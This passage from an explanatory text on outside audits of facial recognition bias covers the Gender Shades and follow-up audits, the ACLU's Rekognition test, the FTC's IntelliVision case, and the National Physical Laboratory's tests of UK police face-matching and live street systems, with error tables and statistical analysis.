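In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that each service labelled wrongly.

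| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised its service as almost 94 per cent accurate. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress that the worst error rate in the study for women with the darkest skin was 47 per cent. That is close to the 50 per cent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

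The Face++ row shows why the researchers split the results by sex and skin type together. The service was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men, so comparing only darker with lighter faces would have hidden that nearly all its errors were on women's faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether differences in photo quality could explain the gaps, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South Africans, a group that included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and whose portraits were consistent in lighting and pose. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker women in this group and nobody else, so differences between the countries' photographs could not fully account for the result.

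The Gender Shades researchers could not establish why the systems made more errors on darker-skinned faces. The companies' documentation did not mention training data, and the researchers only suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in that data. Later writers have been less careful. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in two commercial image generators, describes the failure as rooted partly in training data imbalance. That may well be right, but nobody could have learned it from the systems' outputs.

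### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before naming the companies publicly. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the services again with the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

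| Company | Darker women mislabelled, 2017 | Darker women mislabelled, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Neither Amazon nor Kairos mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), Buolamwini said that Amazon was where its competitors had been a year earlier.

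Public naming may have made the first three companies improve. The timing fits, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But the follow-up cannot confirm this, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too, from a worse start. It gives firmer evidence that neither the photographs nor the faces had made the old error rates unavoidable, since the three companies cut their errors on darker women by between 18 and 30 percentage points on the same portraits.

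IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. Most of the difference probably arose because IBM counted only answers that its service scored above 99 per cent for confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer, using whichever label the service rated as more likely. A customer who needs a label for every photograph will get an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

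A public test set also becomes less useful if vendors train on it. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the portraits by the time of the second audit, but the first paper described the set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) raises the possibility that vendors had since, in effect, trained their services on the portraits, so a good score on them today would be weak evidence. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its photographs secret.

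### Amazon and the members of Congress

Between the two audits, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition on matching faces, the task police use it for. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) explains that the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with a portrait of every member of Congress, using the software's default settings. The test cost $12.33.

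Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, a false positive identification rate of 5.2 per cent. Because the software compared each portrait with photos of 25,000 strangers, about two false matches per million comparisons were enough to produce that rate.

Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. That is 11 of the 28 errors, when an even spread would give five or six. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than 2 per cent of the time, so the gap is probably real, but 28 errors are too few to measure its size. Some of the gap may come from the makeup of the gallery, if many of the arrest photographs were of people of colour.

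Amazon objected to the threshold, which was the default similarity score of 80 per cent. A company spokesperson, quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), called that score acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and said that Amazon guided police to use at least 95 per cent. Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning business, then put the figure for police work at 99 per cent in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He added that police almost always used the software to narrow the field for a human reviewer. The CCTV User Group reports that Amazon repeated the test at 99 per cent against a gallery of 850,000 faces, and Route Fifty reports that the misidentifications fell to zero.

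The ACLU replied that Amazon itself had recommended lower thresholds. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites a 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon. The post showed how to search arrest photographs with a threshold of 85 per cent. ACLU's *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO* reproduces a page from Amazon's website that used a threshold of 80 per cent for checking users' identities by their faces.

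Both sets of results can be correct. The ACLU tested the product with its default settings, and Amazon tested it with the settings its guidance recommended. Which result matters to the public depends on how police use the product, and here the evidence favoured the ACLU's test. The sheriff's office in Washington County, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold (*Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*). *About-Face*, an analysis by the open-government campaign group POGO, adds that the office's system returned the five most likely faces however low they scored.

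The sheriff's office had reasons for this. It treated the faces as leads and barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides, which the ACLU obtained through a freedom of information request, showed a correct match that scored 96.03 per cent. A 99 per cent threshold would have rejected it. Amazon's rerun counted false matches among people who should not have matched anyone, so it could not measure how many real suspects the stricter setting would miss.

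An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99 per cent advice were not using the product irresponsibly. This leaves the company in a weak position, because it had dismissed an outside test for using a setting below its recommendation but accepted that its customer used no minimum at all.

A black-box result holds for the setting the testers used, and a vendor who dislikes the result can nearly always name a different one. Auditors can protect themselves by publishing results at the default setting, the vendor's recommended setting and whatever setting customers use in practice. The ACLU could have done this easily, because Rekognition lets its users choose the threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such option with Microsoft or Face++, whose services returned "male" or "female" without a score.

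### Guessing gender and matching faces

Amazon also disputed the follow-up audit. It said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. It also said that they had not stated their confidence threshold and had used a version of Rekognition that predated large improvements made in November 2018. Amazon had run the newer version on more than 12,000 photographs, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it guessed gender.

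On the first point, Amazon was right about the technology. A service can be poor at guessing sex and good at matching faces. Raji and Buolamwini had also given grounds for the complaint by writing of vulnerabilities in "commercial facial recognition products". A group of researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. According to DevClass, they said that Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed to measure the accuracy of face recognition, and had wanted to show the need for rigorous testing across combined groups. The 26 original signatories included the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

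POGO argued that a system that has trouble classifying people is likely to have trouble recognising them too. In early 2019 this was only a reasonable suspicion about Rekognition. NIST's study at the end of that year did not settle the question, because the differences it found in face matching varied too much between algorithms to be evidence about products NIST had not tested, including Rekognition.

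Amazon's other objections were weaker. It had advised police to use a 99 per cent threshold when identifying suspects, which had little bearing on a service that labels a face as male or female. Its own test grouped people by ethnicity, but Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because it varies widely within an ethnic group. A service could do well on African Americans as a whole and still do badly on the darkest-skinned women among them. The objection about versions fairly described the new product, but customers were using the old one when the auditors tested it in August.

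### The IntelliVision case

A regulator can also combine outside test results with information that no outsider has. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, announced a case against IntelliVision. The Californian company had advertised its face recognition software as having zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

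Published NIST results served as evidence against IntelliVision's accuracy claim. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports the FTC's allegation that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023. Anyone could have checked this without the company's help. But a low ranking does not show bias, because an algorithm can be equally mediocre for everyone.

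The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for its advertised claim of "zero bias." This is easier to prove than bias itself, because the claim is unsupported if the company cannot produce an adequate measurement, whatever the software's real error rates are.

Two further allegations depended on facts from inside the company:

- IntelliVision said that it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. Neither the outputs nor the source code could have revealed that number, so someone had to see the data or the records.
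- IntelliVision said that nobody could fool its software with a photograph or video of a face. An outsider with the product could refute this by holding up a photograph that worked. But the FTC's allegation was that the company lacked the tests to support its claim, and only the company's files or staff could show what tests it had done.

The final order, issued in January 2025, forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect a fake face. The company may not claim effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). Because these terms govern what the company says about its product, IntelliVision could comply by no longer advertising the software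 as unbiased, without changing the software itself.

### Practical limits of outside audits

A test costs little, but an outside auditor still depends on the vendor's permission. Researchers who use a service in ways its provider does not advertise risk breaching the terms of service and, in the United States, possibly the federal law against computer hacking. The Gender Shades team reduced that risk by using the services as any software developer would. A provider can still close an auditor's account. AWS said in its reply that it suspends customers it finds using its services irresponsibly, and AWS decides which uses are irresponsible.

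Online services also change while people are studying them. Raji and Buolamwini tested Rekognition in August, Amazon updated it in November, and they published in January. An auditor should therefore record the date of every test and the version of the service, but a sceptic may still be unable to repeat the test later. IBM withdrew its face analysis service in 2020, so auditors can no longer test it.

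Error rates calculated from an API's answers may leave out some failures. When a service found no face in a portrait, Raji and Buolamwini excluded the portrait, so their error rates cover only the faces that each service detected. The rates therefore omit the kind of failure that led Buolamwini to begin this work, when a program could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

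Auditors also need photographs of faces to test with, and collecting them can harm the people the audit is supposed to protect, as Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in a paper on the ethics of such audits. IBM, trying to correct the imbalance that Gender Shades had exposed, built a more varied collection from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to their use in face recognition.

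The public has no way to query many products. IntelliVision's software is built into other companies' goods, including home security systems, as Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision* notes, so the owner of a camera may not know whose algorithm it contains. In 2019, 134 tenants in Brooklyn opposed their landlord's plan to install a face recognition lock made by StoneLock. More than 90 per cent of the residents were people of colour, and most were women. According to Buolamwini, the landlord had not asked for accuracy figures by demographic group, and StoneLock tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40 per cent of the Fortune 100 companies used its products. The tenants still did not know how often the lock would fail to recognise them.

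## The British police database search: bias found without the code

British police forces share about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain. Investigators search them to identify faces in images from security cameras, phones and doorbell cameras. The search is part of the Police National Database and uses software from the company Cognitec. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports around 25,000 searches a month.

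In a report dated October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory described how accurate this software is and how its error rates differ between groups. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID because the police had that version, whereas NIST cannot tell whether customers run the algorithms it tests. It used the product's ordinary batch-search function and recorded the faces and scores that came back. These results showed a large bias, and no step of the method required the source code.

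### The test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 people from an earlier study for London's Metropolitan Police. These people were actors and extras from agencies, plus police cadets under 18, and all had agreed to take part. The group included 168 White people, 111 Black people and 98 Asian people, which in British statistics usually means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. There were about ten pictures of each person, including mugshot-style portraits, selfies and phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street.

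The laboratory filled the gallery with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. For 3,513 searches, it added one portrait of each of the 401 people to the gallery and searched with their other pictures to see whether the software found the right person. For another 3,914, it removed the portrait of the person in the probe image, so any face scoring above the threshold belonged to someone else.

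With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which a supplier could advertise as 99.9 per cent accuracy. Because that figure excludes searches for people who are not in the gallery, the laboratory measured both kinds of error at five settings. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each group and the overall true positive identification rate (TPIR) in the last row.

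| Group (number of people) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR, everyone (401) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| FPIR, White (168) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| FPIR, Asian (98) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| FPIR, Black (111) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| FPIR, White women (82) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| FPIR, Black women (60) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
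| FPIR, Black men (51) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| TPIR, everyone (401) | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else. For Black men it was one in 250, so a report that split the results only by ethnicity would have hidden the much higher rate for Black women. The rate at that threshold also differed by age. It was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

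Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then missed about 8 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. The misses were also uneven. At that setting, it found 99 per cent of Asian men and 83 per cent of Black men. Missing a suspect is a problem for the police and perhaps for the victim, but it doesn't put anyone under suspicion.

False positives in this kind of search put strangers under suspicion, because an investigator is shown their old custody photographs from the gallery. The laboratory therefore also worked out who those strangers would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. White men make up 69 per cent of arrests in the figures it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they were only 29 per cent of the wrongly returned top candidates. Black women were 1 per cent of arrests and 9 per cent of the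 wrong candidates, and Asian men were 7 per cent of arrests and 27 per cent of the wrong candidates.

Those shares come from a gallery with equal numbers of each group. The real database surely holds far more White men, which would raise their share. The choice of probe images also had a large effect. When the laboratory assumed an even mix of searches instead, Black women made up 37 per cent of the wrong candidates. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

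### One photograph of one woman

The rate of 0.04 per cent for White people seems to come mostly or entirely from one person's searches. The laboratory also gives a standard error, which estimates how far the result would typically move if someone repeated the test on a fresh set of people, and this is 0.04 per cent too. The two figures would match if one person in a group of n had false positives in a share x of his or her searches and everyone else had none, because the average rate and the standard error would both be x/n. If two people had shared the errors equally, the standard error would have been noticeably smaller than the average.

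So the errors almost certainly came from one person. Multiplying 0.04 per cent by 168 people gives that person a rate of about 1 in 15, and since the subjects had about ten photographs each, this can hardly be more than one false match. The rate for White men was zero, so the whole White figure seems to come from one photograph of one woman.

The result that drew most attention when the findings came out was that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That ratio is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the 0.1% comes from one false match in about 800 searches for White women. If that one photograph had scored slightly lower, the White rate would have been zero and the ratio infinite. One more false match would have halved the ratio. A long-run average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 errors could reasonably produce a count of one, so the true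 ratio might be as low as 14 or higher than 3,000.

None of this casts doubt on the bias. Chance affects the gap between the two rates much less than it affects their ratio. The gap was about 10 percentage points, give or take roughly 5, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the groups had equal rates. Ratios can also mislead when the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.70, the software returned a stranger in 72 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the database and 15 per cent of those for White women who were not. The ratio falls from about 100 to less than 5, which looks like an improvement, but the gap grows from about 10 points to 57.

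### What no errors can prove

At 0.90 the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches. It doesn't follow that its error rate is zero, because a rare error may simply not have turned up. A piece of arithmetic that statisticians call the rule of three gives the limit. If each trial goes wrong with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

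(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. No errors in 100 trials leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The limit depends on whether each search or each person counts as a trial. The test included 60 Black women, whose photographs were used in about 585 searches. The limit is 3/585, or 0.5 per cent, if each search is a trial, but 3/60, or 5 per cent, if each woman is. As many as 5 per cent of Black women could therefore have photographs that produce false matches at this setting.

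The smaller figure is too low, because ten pictures of one woman are not ten independent trials. If her face resembles one in the gallery, several of her pictures will probably match it. The results at 0.80 show this clustering. With a false positive rate of 9.9 per cent, 585 independent searches would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, but the laboratory's figure was 2.6, so the searches carried about as much information as 130 independent ones. If errors clustered in the same way at 0.90, the limit would be above 2 per cent.

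The police database is about 105 times as large as the laboratory's gallery, which adds a further doubt. If the true FPIR in the laboratory's gallery was 0.03 per cent, the test would still have produced no false positives about three times in ten. If searches behave like a series of independent comparisons, the same software at the same threshold would then return a stranger in about 3 per cent of searches of the police database's 19 million photographs. At 25,000 searches a month, that could mean several hundred false positives a month.

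That is only a rough guide, because some algorithms do not follow the formula and the real database has a different mix of people. The test pictures were also sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Real probe images are worse, and blur changes the scores in ways this test did not measure.

### When a difference counts as unfair

The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if it meets any one of these conditions:

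- The groups have the same error rates, for example because there are no errors at the threshold in use.
- The rates differ, but the difference is not statistically significant. In other words, if the groups really had equal rates, luck would produce a difference this large at least 5 per cent of the time.
- The difference has no consequences for the people concerned, given how the police use the system.

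The condition about significance is a poor test of fairness, because software can meet it more easily in a small study than in a large one. Cognitec's software failed it at 0.80 with 60 Black women. If the laboratory had recruited only 15 and measured the same rates, the standard error would have doubled to 5.2 points, and the same software would have passed because a gap of 10 points would have fallen just short of significance.

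At 0.85, the false positive rate for Black women was 1.2 per cent, or about seven searches. Black men and White people had no false positives, and Asian men had perhaps two. Black women were 15 per cent of the subjects but had most of the false positives. The laboratory correctly judged that the differences were not statistically significant, but with so few errors, the test had little chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

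The software that the Home Office has chosen to replace Cognitec's is another example. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested it on the same 401 people. At a deliberately loose threshold, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for White women. A test across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex gave a p-value of 0.068, meaning that luck alone would produce differences this large about 7 per cent of the time. This is above the 5 per cent cut-off, so the result was not significant. If the laboratory had tested twice as many people and found the same rates, the p-value would have been about 0.001.

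The result also depends on which groups are compared. A test comparing only Black women with White women, using the figures published for Idemia, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would count as significant. But anyone who picks out the widest gap after seeing the results will find "significant" differences too often, so statisticians require stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The laboratory said it did not need such corrections. That is right for its main finding about Cognitec, because the differences by ethnicity, with a p-value below 0.001, would remain significant even after a strict correction. The overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, probably would not.

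A better rule would have the tester state in advance the largest tolerable gap between groups, and pass the system only if the data ruled out a bigger one. A system tested on too few people would then fail by default. With a limit of one percentage point, and counting by person, a laboratory that saw no false matches would still need about 300 people from each group, so sixty Black women would be too few. With 300 people, the upper bound on the false match rate would be about 3/300, or 1 per cent. But somebody would first have to choose the limit, and NIST's researchers pointed out in 2019 that nobody had done so for any use of biometrics.

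### How the police responded

Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year when the report came out. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reconstructs what happened from internal documents. In September 2024 chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered forces to raise the threshold for a match. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its order the following month.

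The complaint may have been justified, but the fall from 56 to 14 per cent is weak evidence for it, because the figures are the share of searches that returned possible matches, right or wrong. Suppose the stricter setting worked on real searches as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 92 per cent of the people who were in the database and returning no strangers. Then only about 15 per cent of the people the police were looking for were in the database at all. The looser setting would have found nearly all of them too, so the other 41 of the 56 points would have been searches that returned only strangers, and most of what the forces lost under the stricter setting would have been false leads.

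The stricter setting may instead have discarded many real suspects, because a blurred frame from a security camera can give even a correct match a low score. To find out, the police could have taken a sample of the lost matches and checked how many led to the right person. They would have needed time and the case files for this, and the source code would not have helped.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is now in use, but it is probably 0.80 or lower, judging by the published results. The Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, that rate is 97.4 per cent at 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent at 0.80 and 38.5 per cent at 0.75. The Home Office said the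 algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", but if the threshold is 0.80 or lower, those circumstances include normal use.

Those who oversee the police learned of the bias late. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains that the data protection regulator found out only in the week before its statement of 5 December, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs learned of the problem. The association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces noted that publication coincided with the launch of a public consultation on police use of the technology (APCC, 2025).

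The bias was already partly known before 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had found more false positives among women than men and differences between racial groups. They also report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. It is not known how many people officers questioned because of a wrong match, and a person questioned briefly may never learn why.

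### Software from 2020

Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and the police database was last upgraded in 2021. By the time the laboratory published its results, the company was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The two versions contain different algorithms, which Cognitec calls B12 and B16, and between the two releases the company completely replaced the part that finds a face in a picture.

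Cognitec's latest entry in NIST's tables, from 2024, is yet another algorithm, from a separate series with different speed and memory needs. NIST measured a false match rate of 0.5 per cent for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, down from 1.9 per cent for an entry from 2018. Cognitec's marketing manager told Biometric Update that the 2024 algorithm falls somewhere between B12 and B16 in accuracy and bias. Cognitec's results at NIST had therefore improved, but the British police had not benefited from the improvement, and the only evidence that version 5.9 does better is still the company's word.

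In a more extreme case in Australia, the New South Wales police licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it in 2025 in favour of their own adaptation of open-source software. Anyone can read open-source code, but a police force that adopts it still has to measure its errors and update it, as with a commercial product.

Software goes out of date in this way mainly because organisations neglect purchasing and maintenance. A buyer could require the supplier to state which tested algorithm each release contains, and commission a new test at every upgrade. The British police would have needed both. The bias in their existing version had been measured, but if they had upgraded to 5.9 without a test, they would not have known how biased it was.

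### The replacement

The Home Office chose to change supplier. It says it selected an algorithm from Idemia through an open competition, based partly on how well the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. The algorithm is meant for a new national face-matching service.

The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a program that Idemia supplied for encoding faces and running searches, and again worked from the outputs. When the person was in the gallery, the correct photograph scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale. When the person was absent, no photograph scored above 3,051. Any threshold between these two scores gives no missed or false matches in this test, for any group.

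This is strong evidence that the new algorithm is much better than the old one, since both were tested on the same photographs, but weaker evidence of how well it will work for the police. The laboratory found the gap by looking at the scores and then counted errors on those same scores, so it was bound to find none. A stricter trial would fix the threshold first and then test it on new people. The rule of three also applies here, since the test used the same 60 Black women. The gallery also held 180,000 photographs rather than 19 million, and a larger gallery would contain more lookalikes, whose scores would begin to fill the gap from below.

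Outside that range, differences between groups reappear. At a stricter threshold, the software found 95 per cent of people overall, but 98.3 per cent of Asian men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. A force that set the threshold very high to avoid false matches would bring back these differences.

In December 2025 the Home Office said that the police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Eleven months later it made a stronger claim in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), saying that the new algorithm, which the announcement does not name, is "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A test of 401 people cannot prove that an algorithm is highly accurate and has no bias.

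The replacement is also late. In 2025 the ministry expected it to be operating during 2026, but the announcement of 4 November 2026 says that forces can start rolling it out "from next year". The announcement also promises a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology.

### The officers who check the matches

The Home Office and the police have consistently answered the charge of bias by pointing to human review. A trained operator examines the candidates, then an investigating officer checks them again, and both are supposed to treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. The laboratory tested the software without this review, so its figures show how often the software returns a wrong face but not how often an officer accepts one.

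When it published the results, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to look into this. The inspectors reported in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted without enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

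These findings considerably weaken the official defence. Review can compensate for a biased algorithm only if reviewers reliably reject wrong faces, which is hard because the algorithm selects faces that resemble the suspect's. It is also harder to be sceptical of a system that usually returns a possible match. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software. The figure was 56 per cent before the brief change of threshold in 2024.

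No one yet knows how many of those matches were right. To find out, forces would have to record each search, what the officer decided and how the case ended, but the inspectors found that police do not always log even the searches.

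## Face recognition in streets and shops: when the algorithm's test is not enough

British police officers have time to examine the result of a database search, but much less with live facial recognition. Police point a camera at a street, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist, a gallery of people they are looking for. An alert may lead an officer to stop someone within seconds. Shops have used similar systems to look for suspected thieves. Errors in these systems depend on the camera, the light, the crowd and the staff as well as on the algorithm.

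The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three kinds of test:

- A technology evaluation runs an algorithm on stored images or video. The tester knows who is in each picture and can run rival products on the same material, so this is the best way to compare algorithms. It leaves out the cameras and the staff.
- A scenario evaluation runs a complete system on volunteers in a mock setting, such as an imitation airport gate. It can reveal that a camera is badly placed or that the system is too slow, but volunteers are usually few and cooperative.
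- An operational evaluation measures the system in real use. It can show how often staff act on a wrong alert. But the tester seldom knows who walked past, and so cannot count the people the system missed.

NIST's tests of face recognition are technology evaluations.

### The NEC system on the street

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST that their algorithm, made by the Japanese company NEC, performed well. They worked with the National Physical Laboratory to learn how it performed in operational conditions (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) gives the results.

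In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent about 400 volunteers into the crowds at five live police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer was to walk past the cameras ten times. The laboratory later ran the video through NEC's software using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' portraits. It made the same comparison in its test of the police database software, which reused the volunteers' photographs. The footage came from real streets, but the software ran on stored video and no officers took part, so the test was still closer to a technology evaluation than an operational one.

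| Threshold | Walks recognised | Walks with a false alert | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, Black volunteers made 29 per cent of the walks but were two thirds of the people the software falsely matched. At the default of 0.60, so few people had false alerts that the laboratory could not detect a difference between groups. Mansfield recommended 0.60 or higher.

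The settings that decide which faces are clear enough to compare also affected the results. The laboratory loosened them and ran the video again at a threshold of 0.60. The software then recognised 89 per cent of walks instead of 85, and false alerts rose from ten to twelve. The laboratory scaled this result down to a watchlist of 10,000 and estimated about one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass.

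Engineers use the term domain shift for a change in performance when the images a system receives differ from those in its test. For example, at a threshold of 0.66, the software would have recognised the same volunteers in all but 5 of about 1,140 photographs taken with a police phone. On street video, it missed at least one walk in ten, even at the looser threshold of 0.60.

Conditions also varied from street to street, and recognition rates varied as much between deployments as between demographic groups. In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras. Faces appeared smaller and at more of an angle in the replacement's images, and recognition fell until the laboratory adjusted the software. On the most crowded day in London, the system recognised people shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of their walks and taller people on 91 per cent, probably because other people blocked the camera's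 view of shorter people.

The 89 per cent figure may still overstate how well the system performs in real operations. Staff had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones near the camera, and had taken their watchlist portraits over the same one or two days. Real suspects do not cooperate, and their custody photographs may be years old.

### Essex Police and two tests of one product

Essex Police bought a live facial recognition system that uses Corsight software. Jennings (2026) writes in *Equality impact assessment* that no national standard existed at the time, so the force relied on 2022 results that the supplier passed on from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security. Corsight told the force that both agencies had found the differences in its false match rates between groups to be among the smallest of any algorithm.

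The force began using the system in August 2024 and paused it a year later. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the ICO, the data protection regulator, explains that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* instead attributes the pause to the regulator's audit, but the regulator says the pause came before the audit.

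The bias concern came from a University of Cambridge study. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past working police cameras. At the force's threshold of 55, the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. The National Physical Laboratory then published its own test of Corsight's software, which used the 2022 street video at the same threshold and found a recognition rate of 89 per cent.

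The most likely reason for the gap is that the two teams tested different things. The Cambridge figure covers the whole system in Essex, including camera position and lighting, while the laboratory's figure covers only the software, tested on footage from other forces' cameras in bright summer weather. Live software also has to keep up with the crowd. British Transport Police (2026), which polices the railways, warns in its policy that a system set to process too many faces may skip video frames and miss people. A laboratory replaying stored video can avoid this problem. The versions of the software may also have differed.

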